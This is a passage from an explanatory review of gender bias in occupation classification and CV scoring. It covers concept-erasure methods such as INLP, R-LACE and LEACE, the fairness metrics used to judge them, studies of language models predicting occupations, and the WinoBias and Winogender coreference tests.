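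This method hides gender only from linear classifiers. After 35 rounds of removal on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-leaning and female-leaning words fell from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85 percent.

A probe may do no better than guessing gender across the whole collection even when gender is still easy to predict within a single occupation, such as nursing. For the biographies, each round of INLP therefore trains its probe on people from one randomly chosen occupation. In the table of results, the combined gap is the root mean square of the 28 TPR gaps, and the correlation is between an occupation's share of women and its TPR gap for women.

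| Representation | Rounds | Occupation accuracy | Combined TPR gap (points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 20.3 → 12.4 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| fastText vectors | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 18.4 → 8.9 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

The gap shrank by 39 to 52 percent. For fastText, the correlation fell well below the 0.71 that De-Arteaga and colleagues found after scrubbing, even though the pronouns were still in the text. But accuracy on BERT's vectors fell by 5.7 percentage points, or about 5,600 more mistakes among the 98,344 people in the test set. The gap may therefore have narrowed partly because the classifier got worse at classifying people of the favoured gender correctly, rather than better at classifying the other gender.

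### Erasure as a contest

*Null It Out* gives no probe scores for the biographies. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) measured them for BERT in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* and compared INLP with two methods that train an eraser against a probe.

The older of these, gradient reversal, works during training. The encoder feeds its vector to an occupation classifier and also to an adversary that tries to predict gender. Training normally adjusts every weight along its gradient, in the direction that reduces the error. The adversary's own weights follow this rule, so it gets better at detecting gender. When the adversary's gradient reaches the encoder, however, the method reverses its sign, so the encoder changes in the way that makes the adversary worse. In effect, the encoder minimises

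$$L_{\text{occupation}} - \lambda L_{\text{gender}},$$

where each *L* is a classifier's error and *λ* sets how much weight hiding gender receives.

Ravfogel and colleagues' own method, R-LACE, searches for the projection that maximizes the error of the best possible linear probe, without changing the encoder. The table compares the methods on frozen BERT, whose weights are unchanged since pretraining, and on fine-tuned BERT, whose weights the researchers trained further to predict occupations. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5 percent of the time.

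| BERT and treatment | Gender probe accuracy | Occupation accuracy | Combined TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no erasure | 99.3% | 79.1% | 14.5 |
| Frozen, INLP, 1 round | 99.0% | 79.1% | 13.7 |
| Frozen, INLP, 100 rounds | 53.2% | 71.9% | 9.9 |
| Frozen, R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 10.9 |
| Fine-tuned, no erasure | 96.9% | 85.1% | 12.3 |
| Fine-tuned, INLP, 100 rounds | 53.0% | 85.0% | 11.3 |
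| Fine-tuned, R-LACE, 1 direction | 54.6% | 85.1% | 11.7 |
| Fine-tuned with gradient reversal, linear adversary | 99.2% | 84.9% | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned with gradient reversal, neural adversary | 99.6% | 84.9% | 12.8 |

R-LACE can hide gender from a linear probe with little loss of accuracy. On frozen BERT, it needed to remove only one direction and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, compared with 7.2 points for INLP. However, three quarters of the TPR gap remained. In fine-tuned BERT, R-LACE reduced gender recovery almost to chance, but the TPR gap fell by only 0.6 points, less than the variation between training runs (about 1.1 points).

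Gradient reversal did not even hide gender. By the end of training, its adversaries predicted gender with close to chance accuracy, but new probes recovered it more than 99 percent of the time. The encoder had learned to prevent the adversary it was trained against from detecting gender, but had not removed the information. A fair test of erasure therefore needs a probe that was not used to train the encoder.

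Debiasing a language model before fine-tuning has a related weakness. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) applied three debiasing methods to seven pretrained models and found that the models relearned social biases when fine-tuned on later tasks, including predicting occupations from these biographies.

### Making the averages equal

Gender can be removed linearly in one step, without adversarial training or repeated rounds. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues did this in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) by projecting out the difference between the two groups' average vectors. On word vectors, this removed gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

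*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) explains why this works. It proves that the groups have the same average vector if and only if no linear classifier can predict the attribute with a lower loss than a constant guess. The loss is the penalty that training minimises, and the result holds for all convex losses, which include the usual ones. The proof that equal averages rule out such a classifier is short. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. With a convex loss, the average penalty over a group is at least the penalty for that average score. If both groups have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, so the classifier can't do better than giving everyone that score.

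Many edits would make the averages equal. The method of Belrose and colleagues, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), is the linear edit that moves the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu).$$

Here *μ* is the average of all the vectors. The matrix *W* rescales the data so that its dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *P* picks out the part of the rescaled vector that varies with gender, *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from *x*. For two genders, this removes one direction. The formula uses only averages and covariances, so it doesn't require training a probe.

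On BERT's vectors for the biographies, LEACE reduced the combined TPR gap from 19.8 to 8.4 points and the gap's correlation with the share of women from 0.867 to 0.392. Occupation accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent and the gap went back up to 15.8 points, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. Both classifiers used the same edited vectors, with the same leakage, so the difference came entirely from the classifier.

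### Eight methods compared

Shen and colleagues tested directly whether models with less leakage also have smaller gaps. They trained eight kinds of model, five times each, on the biographies and on tweets labelled happy or sad. The sensitive attribute for the tweets was whether the author wrote in African American English or Standard American English. In the training data, 80 percent of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80 percent of the sad ones were in Standard American English, while the test data were balanced.

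One model had no treatment. INLP and a set of three adversaries were meant to remove the attribute from the representation. FairBatch and a reweighting method instead changed how much each group counted in training, to make the errors more equal. A "gated" model gave the classifier the person's group rather than removing it.

The other two models used contrastive learning, which pulls together the vectors of texts with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. Shen and colleagues added a term that mixes the groups, either across the whole dataset or separately within each label. They measured leakage with a small neural network, which can also find nonlinear traces.

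| Method | Biographies: occupation accuracy | Biographies: gender probe accuracy | Biographies: TPR gap (points) | Tweets: dialect probe accuracy | Tweets: TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 82.3% | 98.0% | 14.9 | 87.9% | 38.8 |
| INLP | 82.3% | 97.6% | 11.4 | 86.7% | 14.4 |
| Three adversaries | 81.9% | 88.6% | 9.4 | 78.8% | 9.6 |
| Gated model | 83.7% | 100.0% | 9.6 | 100.0% | 9.9 |
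| FairBatch | 82.2% | 98.0% | 10.5 | 88.4% | 9.4 |
| Reweighting | 81.7% | 97.2% | 11.6 | 85.7% | 9.9 |
| Contrastive, mixed overall | 82.1% | 76.3% | 15.7 | 54.2% | 11.9 |
| Contrastive, mixed within labels | 81.8% | 84.9% | 14.8 | 80.1% | 15.9 |

On the biographies, the contrastive model that mixed the genders overall hid gender best but had the largest TPR gap between genders. The gated model revealed gender completely, yet had the highest accuracy and one of the smallest gaps. Across methods, the correlation between hiding the attribute and equal TPRs was 0.072 for the tweets and −0.222 for the biographies.

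Those two correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they rest on only eight methods. Shen and colleagues fitted a distribution to the results of each family of methods and drew 20,000 simulated points from it, which gave the families equal weight but added no new evidence. A different choice of methods could have produced different correlations. But the individual cases still refute the assumption that hiding an attribute is necessary or sufficient for small gaps.

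### Two kinds of independence

Probability theory explains how this can happen. Let *X* be the representation, *A* the person's gender, *Y* the true occupation and *Ŷ* the predicted one. De-Arteaga and colleagues' guarantee of equal TPRs applies if *X* is independent of gender among people with the same occupation:

$$X \perp A \mid Y \;\Rightarrow\; P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=1, Y=y).$$

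Most erasure methods aim for something else, namely that *X* is independent of gender across the whole population. This makes the rates of prediction equal, which is demographic parity:

$$X \perp A \;\Rightarrow\; P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=1).$$

A classifier can predict an occupation at equal rates for women and men and still have very unequal TPRs. Suppose 10 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men are surgeons, and a classifier labels 25 people of each gender "surgeon".

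| | Surgeons | Labelled "surgeon" | Surgeons found | TPR | Others wrongly labelled "surgeon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 | 25 | 10 | 100% | 15 |
| Men | 40 | 25 | 25 | 62.5% | 0 |

The classifier finds every female surgeon but can find only 25 of the 40 male ones, so the TPR gap is 37.5 points. Equal prediction rates don't require this gap. The classifier could find 6 of the women and 24 of the men, a TPR of 60 percent for both, but to keep prediction rates equal it would have to label 19 women who aren't surgeons as "surgeon".

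In this example, a classifier that labels the same number of women and men "surgeon" must make at least 30 mistakes among the 200 people, because the true numbers differ by 30. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 85 percent, however informative the text is, whereas requiring equal TPRs doesn't limit accuracy in this way.

Because gender can be guessed correctly from occupation alone 62 percent of the time, a representation that equalizes true positive rates across genders may have to retain some information about gender. *TaCo* plots the accuracy of the best possible guess from occupation as a lower limit on how far erasure can reduce gender prediction. R-LACE got below 62 percent only because its probe was linear, and a nonlinear probe could still have inferred gender from occupation.

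Linear erasure doesn't guarantee equal prediction rates. LEACE makes the average scores of women and men equal, but a classifier uses a cut-off to turn scores into labels. Suppose four women score 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and four men score 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.5 selects three of the women and one of the men.

A guarantee for one population also does not carry over to others. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can ensure demographic parity for every classifier built on it and every population. A method fitted to remove gender from vectors of web biographies is therefore not guaranteed to work on job applications.

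### Erasing gender within each occupation

An eraser could instead aim to make the vectors independent of gender within each occupation. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflicts with erasing gender overall. To see why in the surgeon example, let *s* be the average vector of surgeons and *o* that of everyone else, and suppose that these averages are the same for women and men. The average vector is then 0.1*s* + 0.9*o* for all women and 0.4*s* + 0.6*o* for all men, a difference of 0.3(*s* − *o*).

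LEACE requires that difference to be zero, which is possible only if *s* equals *o*. But then no linear classifier could distinguish surgeons from other people better than a constant guess. An overall eraser must therefore either remove the linear signal for the occupation or leave some linear trace of gender within occupations. The refitted classifier may have used that trace when the gap rose from 8.4 to 15.8 points.

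TC-LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, applies a single projection that makes the groups' averages equal within each label. They tested it on images rather than text. In one experiment, the task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which strongly correlates with the diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the task performance that a linear classifier lost under LEACE, and it leaked about as much information about the tube as LEACE did among patients with the same diagnosis.

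INLP has a similar aim when it uses a single occupation in each round. This may be one reason it halved BERT's gap in *Null It Out* even with a retrained classifier, but it also removed 300 dimensions, so the cause is hard to isolate. Choosing the better target doesn't guarantee success. The contrastive model that mixed genders within each occupation hardly changed the gap, and a probe could still identify gender from its representations 84.9 percent of the time. Shen and colleagues suspect that contrastive learning works poorly with as many as 28 labels.

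### When the probe finds the wrong direction

INLP and gradient reversal both rely on a probe to locate gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argued that this can do more harm than good. If most surgeons in the training data are men, a probe can use surgical vocabulary as a clue to gender. Kumar et al. proved that a probe may do this even when other features predict gender perfectly. This can happen because a common training method maximizes the distance between the class boundary and the nearest examples, and using the extra clue can increase that distance.

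If the probe learns the wrong gender direction, the projection from the start of this section can make a classifier's output depend on gender when it didn't before. Suppose that the first number in each vector measures surgical vocabulary, and that the second is positive for masculine wording and negative for feminine wording. The correct gender direction is (0, 1), but the probe learns (0.6, 0.8). A man with the vector (1, 2) and a woman with the vector (1, −2) have equally surgical biographies, and a classifier that labels anyone with a positive first number "surgeon" gives both of them that label. Projection changes the man's vector to (−0.32, 0.24) and the woman's to (1.6, −1.2), so the same classifier now labels only the woman "surgeon".

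To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted attribute never varied, so it could not help them predict the label. Erasing the attribute should therefore have left their accuracy unchanged, but where attribute and label were correlated, INLP reduced accuracy to below 60 percent on two yes-or-no tasks with tweets: detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, with gender as the attribute, and sentiment analysis, with race as the attribute. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem, because in a synthetic task the classifier depended more on the unwanted attribute when its accuracy began to drop than it had before any erasure.

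These results also undermine amnesic probing, which takes any drop in accuracy after erasure as evidence that the model was using the attribute. Here accuracy dropped even though the models weren't using the attribute.

The collapse was more severe than anything in the biography experiments. Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier fixed in these tests, whereas INLP normally retrains the final layer, which can repair some of the mixing. But retraining can't restore information that the projection deleted. INLP lost 7.2 points on frozen BERT, compared with 0.3 for R-LACE, which suggests that INLP deleted a lot of information about occupations. LEACE trains no probe, but it can't fully separate the two signals either. In the surgeon example, the difference between the average man and the average woman consists entirely of information about who is a surgeon.

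### The price of removing nonlinear traces

More recent work also tries to hide attributes from nonlinear probes. Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that no practical method could hide an attribute from every possible probe without damaging the vectors, unless its designers knew in detail how the data was generated.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that removing slightly more gender information from the vectors for the biographies can greatly reduce occupation accuracy. Its method, LEOPARD, matches the distributions of the groups rather than just their averages. With a rank of 200, which limits the erased vectors to 200 dimensions, the best setting for hiding gender reduced a probe's accuracy in predicting gender to 56.8 percent, and occupation accuracy was 68.5 percent. With a rank of 50, gender accuracy was 2.8 points lower, at 54.0 percent, but occupation accuracy was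 14.3 points lower, at 54.2 percent.

The biographies remain a standard benchmark for such methods, and *MUtE* (2026) and *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) use them. However, even a method that removed all gender information from the vectors would guarantee only that the classifier predicts each occupation at the same rate for women and men. If the share of surgeons differs between women and men, the classifier could still miss surgeons of one gender far more often than those of the other.

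## Biographies and CVs under current embedding and language models

The classifiers described so far were trained, mostly on fastText or BERT vectors, to predict occupations that people had stated themselves. An employer might instead train a program on the possibly unfair scores that recruiters gave past applicants, or skip the training and ask a language model to read the text. Studies published in 2026 tested both approaches.

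### Scoring CVs with nine embedding models

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, trained CV scorers on FairCVdb, a collection of 24,000 synthetic applicants with equal numbers of women and men. Each applicant has a short biography and numerical attributes such as education, experience, language skills and how well their occupation fits the job. Each also has an unbiased suitability score between 0 and 1 and a second score with a gender bias built in. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained on the biased scores, because real employers rarely have unbiased ones, and used the unbiased scores only to check which applicants deserved a high ranking.

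They compared nine ways of turning the biography into a vector. FastText and GloVe give each word a fixed vector, while BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet are contextual encoders. For these five, the biography's vector is the average of its word vectors. Two others, all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, are encoders with extra training to represent whole sentences, and the last two are commercial embedding models from OpenAI. A small neural network combined each vector with the numerical attributes and predicted the score.

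A similar network, trained to predict gender, served as the probe. It was right 96.9 to 99.5 percent of the time on the original biographies and 74.5 to 80.2 percent of the time after scrubbing; guessing would be right half the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues reached only 65.5 to 68.2 percent on scrubbed text, but they had balanced the genders within each occupation. FairCVdb balances occupations only by broad sector, so a specific occupation may have helped the probe guess gender.

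Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared errors by taking the 100 test applicants with the highest unbiased scores and checking how many were also in the scorer's top 100. The share of each gender that was is its TPR for this ranking task. The published rates imply that the 100 applicants with the highest unbiased scores were 51 women and 49 men. With GloVe vectors of the original biographies, the scorer's top 100 included 48 of these men but only 18 of these women, a TPR gap of 62.7 percentage points.

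The table gives this gap for all nine models. "Adversary" means that the network also trained with gradient reversal to hide gender.

| Embedding | Gender probe, original | Gender probe, scrubbed | Gap, original | Gap, original with adversary | Gap, scrubbed | Gap, scrubbed with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 98.5% | 74.5% | 56.8 | 33.1 | 19.0 | 17.0 |
| GloVe | 97.6% | 75.7% | 62.7 | 19.0 | 20.8 | 17.2 |
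| BERT | 99.0% | 77.4% | 52.6 | 44.9 | 15.0 | 23.2 |
| RoBERTa | 96.9% | 76.8% | 54.5 | 21.2 | 12.9 | 25.0 |
| MPNet | 99.3% | 77.0% | 54.5 | 25.1 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 97.7% | 75.4% | 48.6 | 27.1 | 12.9 | 23.2 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 98.4% | 74.9% | 52.6 | 30.8 | 20.9 | 13.1 |
| OpenAI, large | 99.5% | 80.2% | 48.8 | 39.1 | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| OpenAI, small | 99.2% | 76.6% | 52.7 | 35.1 | 8.9 | 25.2 |

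(BERT's 44.9 is the difference between its published rates for men and women. The published gap of 48.6 does not match those rates and is probably a misprint.)

The gaps on the original biographies are large even though Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys chose each scorer's settings partly for fairness. Among settings whose error was within 30 percent of the most accurate setting's, they chose the one that gave women and men the most similar scores. GloVe had the largest gap, yet it came closest to the scores it was trained on, with an average error of 0.029. When the training scores are biased, a low error can mean that the program has learned the bias well.

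Scrubbing cut the gap to 8.9–20.9 points. The scorers found 31–36 of the 51 deserving women, up from 18–24, and 38–42 of the 49 deserving men, down from 44–48. Scrubbing usually helps less in occupation prediction. The difference is probably that the bias in FairCVdb's scores depends directly on gender, so a scorer with less information about an applicant's gender reproduces less of the bias, whereas in occupation prediction many of the words that reveal gender are also evidence about the job.

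Leakage remaining after scrubbing again predicted the gap poorly. FastText and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 leaked the least but had two of the three largest gaps, while OpenAI's large model leaked the most and had a smaller gap than either.

Adversarial training narrowed the gap for every model on the original biographies, but scrubbing alone worked better for eight of the nine. Adding the adversary after scrubbing narrowed the gap for five models and widened it for four. In those four cases, the scorer mainly got better at finding men. With BERT, for example, the number of deserving men it found rose from 40 to 45, while the number of deserving women rose from 34 to 35.

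The groups are so small that one applicant changes a group's rate by about two points, and Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys evaluated each final model once. The drop from over 48 points to 21 or less is far too large and consistent to be chance, but the ranking of the nine models after scrubbing could easily change with another test set.

### Known bias, invented applicants

Researchers can use FairCVdb to study unfair labels, which "Bias in Bios" does not contain. Real hiring records do not include the score an unbiased recruiter would have given, so nobody could calculate the table's recall rates from them. FairCVdb's synthetic data show that a scorer can learn to pass over qualified women even when there are equal numbers of women and men with about equal qualifications. In occupation prediction, by contrast, the gaps mostly follow the gender balance of each job.

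But the experiment cannot show how large the gap would be at a real company, because the dataset's designers chose how much bias to put into the scores. Real CVs also contain clues to gender, such as the women's college and scouting activities that Parasurama and Sedoc found, so scrubbing may remove less of the signal. And recruiters may be unfair in ways that do not depend on knowing an applicant's gender. If they marked down everyone with a career break, and more women than men had taken one, deleting pronouns would not help.

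Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys recount how Amazon dropped a recruiting model that had learned from mostly male hiring records to penalise CVs containing terms associated with women.

An employer can also rank CVs without past scores. An embedding model turns the job advertisement and every CV into vectors, and the CVs whose vectors lie closest to the advertisement's rank highest. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) examined this use in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, cite that study as evidence that biases encoded in a model can lead to unequal treatment of job candidates. They also describe JobFair, a 2024 benchmark in which commercial language models ranked CVs and consistently favoured women across several industries, whereas the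 unfair rankings in FairCVdb disadvantage women.

### Asking a language model for the occupation

A language model can predict a person's occupation without being trained on the biographies. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models a random sample of 30,000 biographies from "Bias in Bios". Each prompt contained one biography and the list of 28 occupations, from which the model had to choose one. The models were small by current standards, with 0.36 to 9 billion parameters (learned weights), so the results may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

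Kher and colleagues measured fairness by comparing the occupations that a model predicted for women with those it predicted for men:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{28}\left|P(\hat{Y}=k \mid A=0) - P(\hat{Y}=k \mid A=1)\right|.$$

For each occupation *k*, the formula takes the difference between the share of women and the share of men who receive that label. Half the sum of these differences is the share of women whose labels would have to change for the two distributions to match. These are some of the results:

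| Model | Accuracy | Distribution gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 13.9% | 24.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.7% | 13.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 20.7 |
| Gemma2-2B | 66.9% | 27.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | 74.6% | 23.5 |

Gemma2-9B was the most accurate of the 16, but it was less accurate than Ravfogel and colleagues' BERT, a much smaller and older model that reached 85.1 percent after fine-tuning on the biographies.

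The gap is harder to interpret because it extends demographic parity to 28 occupations, so it would not be zero even for a perfect classifier. About 9 percent of the women in the collection are nurses, compared with 1 percent of the men, and that difference alone adds about 4 points to the gap.

We can estimate the total for a perfect classifier from a figure in an earlier section. If a population has equal numbers of women and men, the best guess of gender from occupation has an accuracy of 50 percent plus half the gap between the true occupations of women and men. On these biographies, that guess is right about 62 percent of the time, so the gap is roughly 24 points. This is approximate because women make up 46.1 percent of the sample, not half.

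Gemma2-9B's gap of 23.5 is therefore about what a perfect classifier would have. But this measure, like demographic parity, does not show whether the TPRs are equal. OLMo2-7B's gap is several points above the estimate, which suggests that its mistakes exaggerate the real differences between women's and men's occupations. Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B are almost equally accurate, but their gaps are 7 points apart.

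A very small gap can also be a bad sign. SmolLM2-1.7B has the smallest gap in the study but is wrong about more than 70 percent of people. A program that always answered "professor" would have a gap of zero and would be right slightly more often than SmolLM2-1.7B, because 30 percent of the people in the sample are professors.

This matters for anyone who uses the gap to choose a model. Kher and colleagues rate each model by its accuracy minus *λ* times its gap, where *λ* expresses how much the user cares about fairness. Gemma2-9B ranks first when *λ* is 1. Qwen3-8B overtakes it at about 2.8, and SmolLM2-1.7B ranks first above about 5.1. So a user who cares strongly about this kind of fairness would choose one of the least accurate models.

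### Higher accuracy for women, large gaps within occupations

In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) counted errors by gender for two of Meta's language models on a reduced version of the same collection. Llama-3.1, with 8 billion parameters, correctly labelled 76.4 percent of the women and 69.2 percent of the men, but its combined TPR gap was 28.5 points. Llama-3.2, with 3 billion parameters, correctly labelled 74.8 percent of the women and 68.7 percent of the men, with a combined gap of 25.6 points.

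An invented example with two occupations shows how a model can be better for women overall and still have large gaps.

| | Nurses | Nurses found | Surgeons | Surgeons found | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 10 (50%) | 82% |
| Men | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 64 (80%) | 74% |

The model correctly identifies female nurses 40 percentage points more often than male nurses, and female surgeons 30 points less often than male surgeons. The combined gap is 35 points. Overall, the model identifies women's occupations correctly more often than men's because most of the women are nurses, whom it recognises well, and the few female surgeons hardly affect the average.

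The Llama gaps are larger than those of the trained classifiers in the previous section, which ranged from about 12 to 20 points before treatment. The smaller test set may explain part of the difference. When an occupation has only a few dozen people of one gender, chance errors in their TPR inflate the combined gap.

Lin and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps by instructing the models to be fair, but Llama-3.1's gap stayed at 28.9 points and Llama-3.2's rose to 30.9. They got much better results by intervening inside the model. They wrote sentences that differed only in the stated gender, traced which inputs to the model's last layer contributed most to the differences in its predictions, and then fixed those inputs at a constant value.

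This reduced Llama-3.1's combined gap from 28.5 to 6.5 points, while overall accuracy fell only from 72.4 to 71.2 percent. Narrowing the gap increased errors for women, for whom accuracy fell from 76.4 to 70.6 percent, while accuracy for men rose from 69.2 to 71.6 percent. In Llama-3.2 the gap fell from 25.6 to 10.5 points and overall accuracy rose from 71.5 to 75.0 percent. None of the erasure methods in the previous section narrowed the gap this much with so little loss of overall accuracy. However, Lin and colleagues give one figure per model, without the variation between runs, so the result needs repeating on the full collection.

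### Retraining a model on its own biographies

Language models also write biographies, and some of that text ends up in the training data of later models. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this feedback loop in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* by repeatedly retraining a model on its own output.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with about half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies split equally among the 28 occupations. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on those, repeating the process for five rounds. In the "seeded" version, the model continued real biographies from their first 30 tokens (words or parts of words), so about half of the average text was model-generated. In the "few-shot" version, they gave the model three real examples and had it write a complete biography for a given occupation.

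Proskurina and colleagues also varied which model they trained in each round. In the recursive regime, they kept training the latest model. In the iterative regime, the latest model generated the new biographies, but they trained the original model on them each time, so changes to the weights did not accumulate.

After each round, the model classified about 19,600 human-written biographies, each as either the correct occupation or one fixed alternative, such as physician for nurses or paralegal for attorneys. Random guessing is right half the time, so the results are not comparable with those from tests with 28 options. The table shows the combined TPR gap in percentage points, starting with the model trained once on human text.

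| Training text and regime | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Seeded, recursive | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Few-shot, recursive | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Seeded, iterative | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Few-shot, iterative | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

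The gap was above its starting value in all 20 measurements after training on generated text, and below it in all four after further training on human text. This is good evidence that the generated text, rather than the extra training, widened the gap. The effect also appeared in the iterative regime, so it does not depend on accumulated changes to the weights.

For some occupations, the TPR gap widened steadily in the direction of the stereotype. In the seeded recursive regime, the TPR for male nurses started 8.8 points below that for female nurses and was 42.8 points below it after five rounds. For attorneys, women's disadvantage grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points. The alternative label for attorneys was paralegal, and about 85 percent of the paralegals in the original collection are women.

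One possible explanation is that a model tends to generate the most typical version of the text it was trained on. Repeated training on generated text can make rare cases disappear, an effect researchers call model collapse. Male nurses are rare in the training data, so the details that distinguish their biographies may be among the first lost.

Gaps for other occupations fluctuated. The gap for physicians went from 14.8 points to 29.0, 14.8, 5.1, 43.7 and 11.8. The peak of 20.4 in the seeded regime is partly due to the single reading of 43.7, so the exact size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

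In the few-shot recursive regime, the gap rose to 18.8 points and then fell back to 13.5, but it fell because the model was getting worse at everything. Its accuracy at choosing occupations dropped from 80.1 to 71.7 percent. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, its score fell from 42.1 to 24.6 percent, no better than guessing. The gap for attorneys shrank from 43.8 points after two rounds to 0.2 after five because the model had stopped telling attorneys from paralegals, and so treated women and men alike.

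Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of collapse appear and could serve as an early warning. The first seeded recursive round supports this conclusion, because the gap widened by 2.7 points while the MMLU score hardly changed. The evidence from later rounds is less clear. By the time the gap reached 20.4 points, the model had lost more than 8 points on MMLU, and it lost nearly as many when trained only on human text.

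They also point out that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, kept improving while the gap widened. But they calculated perplexity on each round's own training text. Generated text may be easier to predict, so the improvement does not show that the model was getting better at predicting human-written text.

The experiment used one very small model without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. That training can change whom a model writes about. Gadhia and colleagues asked successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. After the first, second and third stages of assistant training, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3, 2.8 and 3.1 times those of the original model. Differences between occupations remained, and carpenters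 were still almost always men. Biographies written by an assistant might therefore include more women overall while keeping stereotypes about who does which job, and a model retrained on them could develop different gaps from Qwen's.

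## Pronouns and occupations: WinoBias and Winogender

Women's and men's biographies differ in many ways besides the pronouns. Coreference tests avoid this difficulty with minimal pairs, such as two sentences about a physician and a secretary that differ only in whether the pronoun is "he" or "she". Two independent papers with the main title *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* introduced tests of this kind in 2018. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced WinoBias, and Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) introduced Winogender.

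Both tests are named after Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either of two people or things. Readers can easily use their knowledge of the world to tell which one the pronoun refers to, but programs that rely on word statistics often fail.

### Forty occupations in opposing pairs

Zhao and colleagues chose 40 occupations from US labour statistics for 2017, ranging from carpenters (2 percent women) to secretaries (95 percent). They labelled each occupation male or female by its majority, which gave 20 of each. Salespeople (48 percent women) therefore count as male and editors (52 percent) as female, though both occupations are nearly balanced. The labels also reflect employment rather than popular images, so accountants (61 percent women) count as female.

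Each WinoBias sentence mentions one occupation held mostly by men and one held mostly by women. The 3,160 sentences, half for development and half for final testing, follow two patterns.

- **Type 1** sentences require knowledge of the world. An example is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Nothing in the grammar shows who "he" is, but an overwhelmed person has a reason to hire help.
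- **Type 2** sentences can be solved from grammar as well. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", the pronoun cannot refer to the secretary, because English would then require "himself" or "herself".

Both examples are pro-stereotypical because most physicians are men. Replacing "he" with "she" and "him" with "her" makes them anti-stereotypical without changing the correct answer. Every sentence appears in one version with a male pronoun and one with a female pronoun, so each occupation is the correct answer equally often for both genders.

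A system passes WinoBias if it is equally accurate on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, for both sentence types. Failing shows that a system is biased, but Zhao and colleagues note that it may be biased even if it passes.

Both test sets are still in use. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) applies them to language models, and *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that the models it tested had occupational stereotypes in the same directions as the WinoBias labels.

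### How the average difference of 21.1 arises

Zhao and colleagues tested three systems from different periods of research. Stanford's rule-based system applies hand-written rules in a fixed order. Berkeley's feature-based system learns a weight for each of many simple clues. The University of Washington's neural system, the most accurate published system at the time, builds a vector for each phrase from word embeddings and learns to score how likely two phrases are to refer to the same person. The feature-based and neural systems learned from OntoNotes, a large collection of English text in which people marked the phrases that refer to the same thing.

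The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

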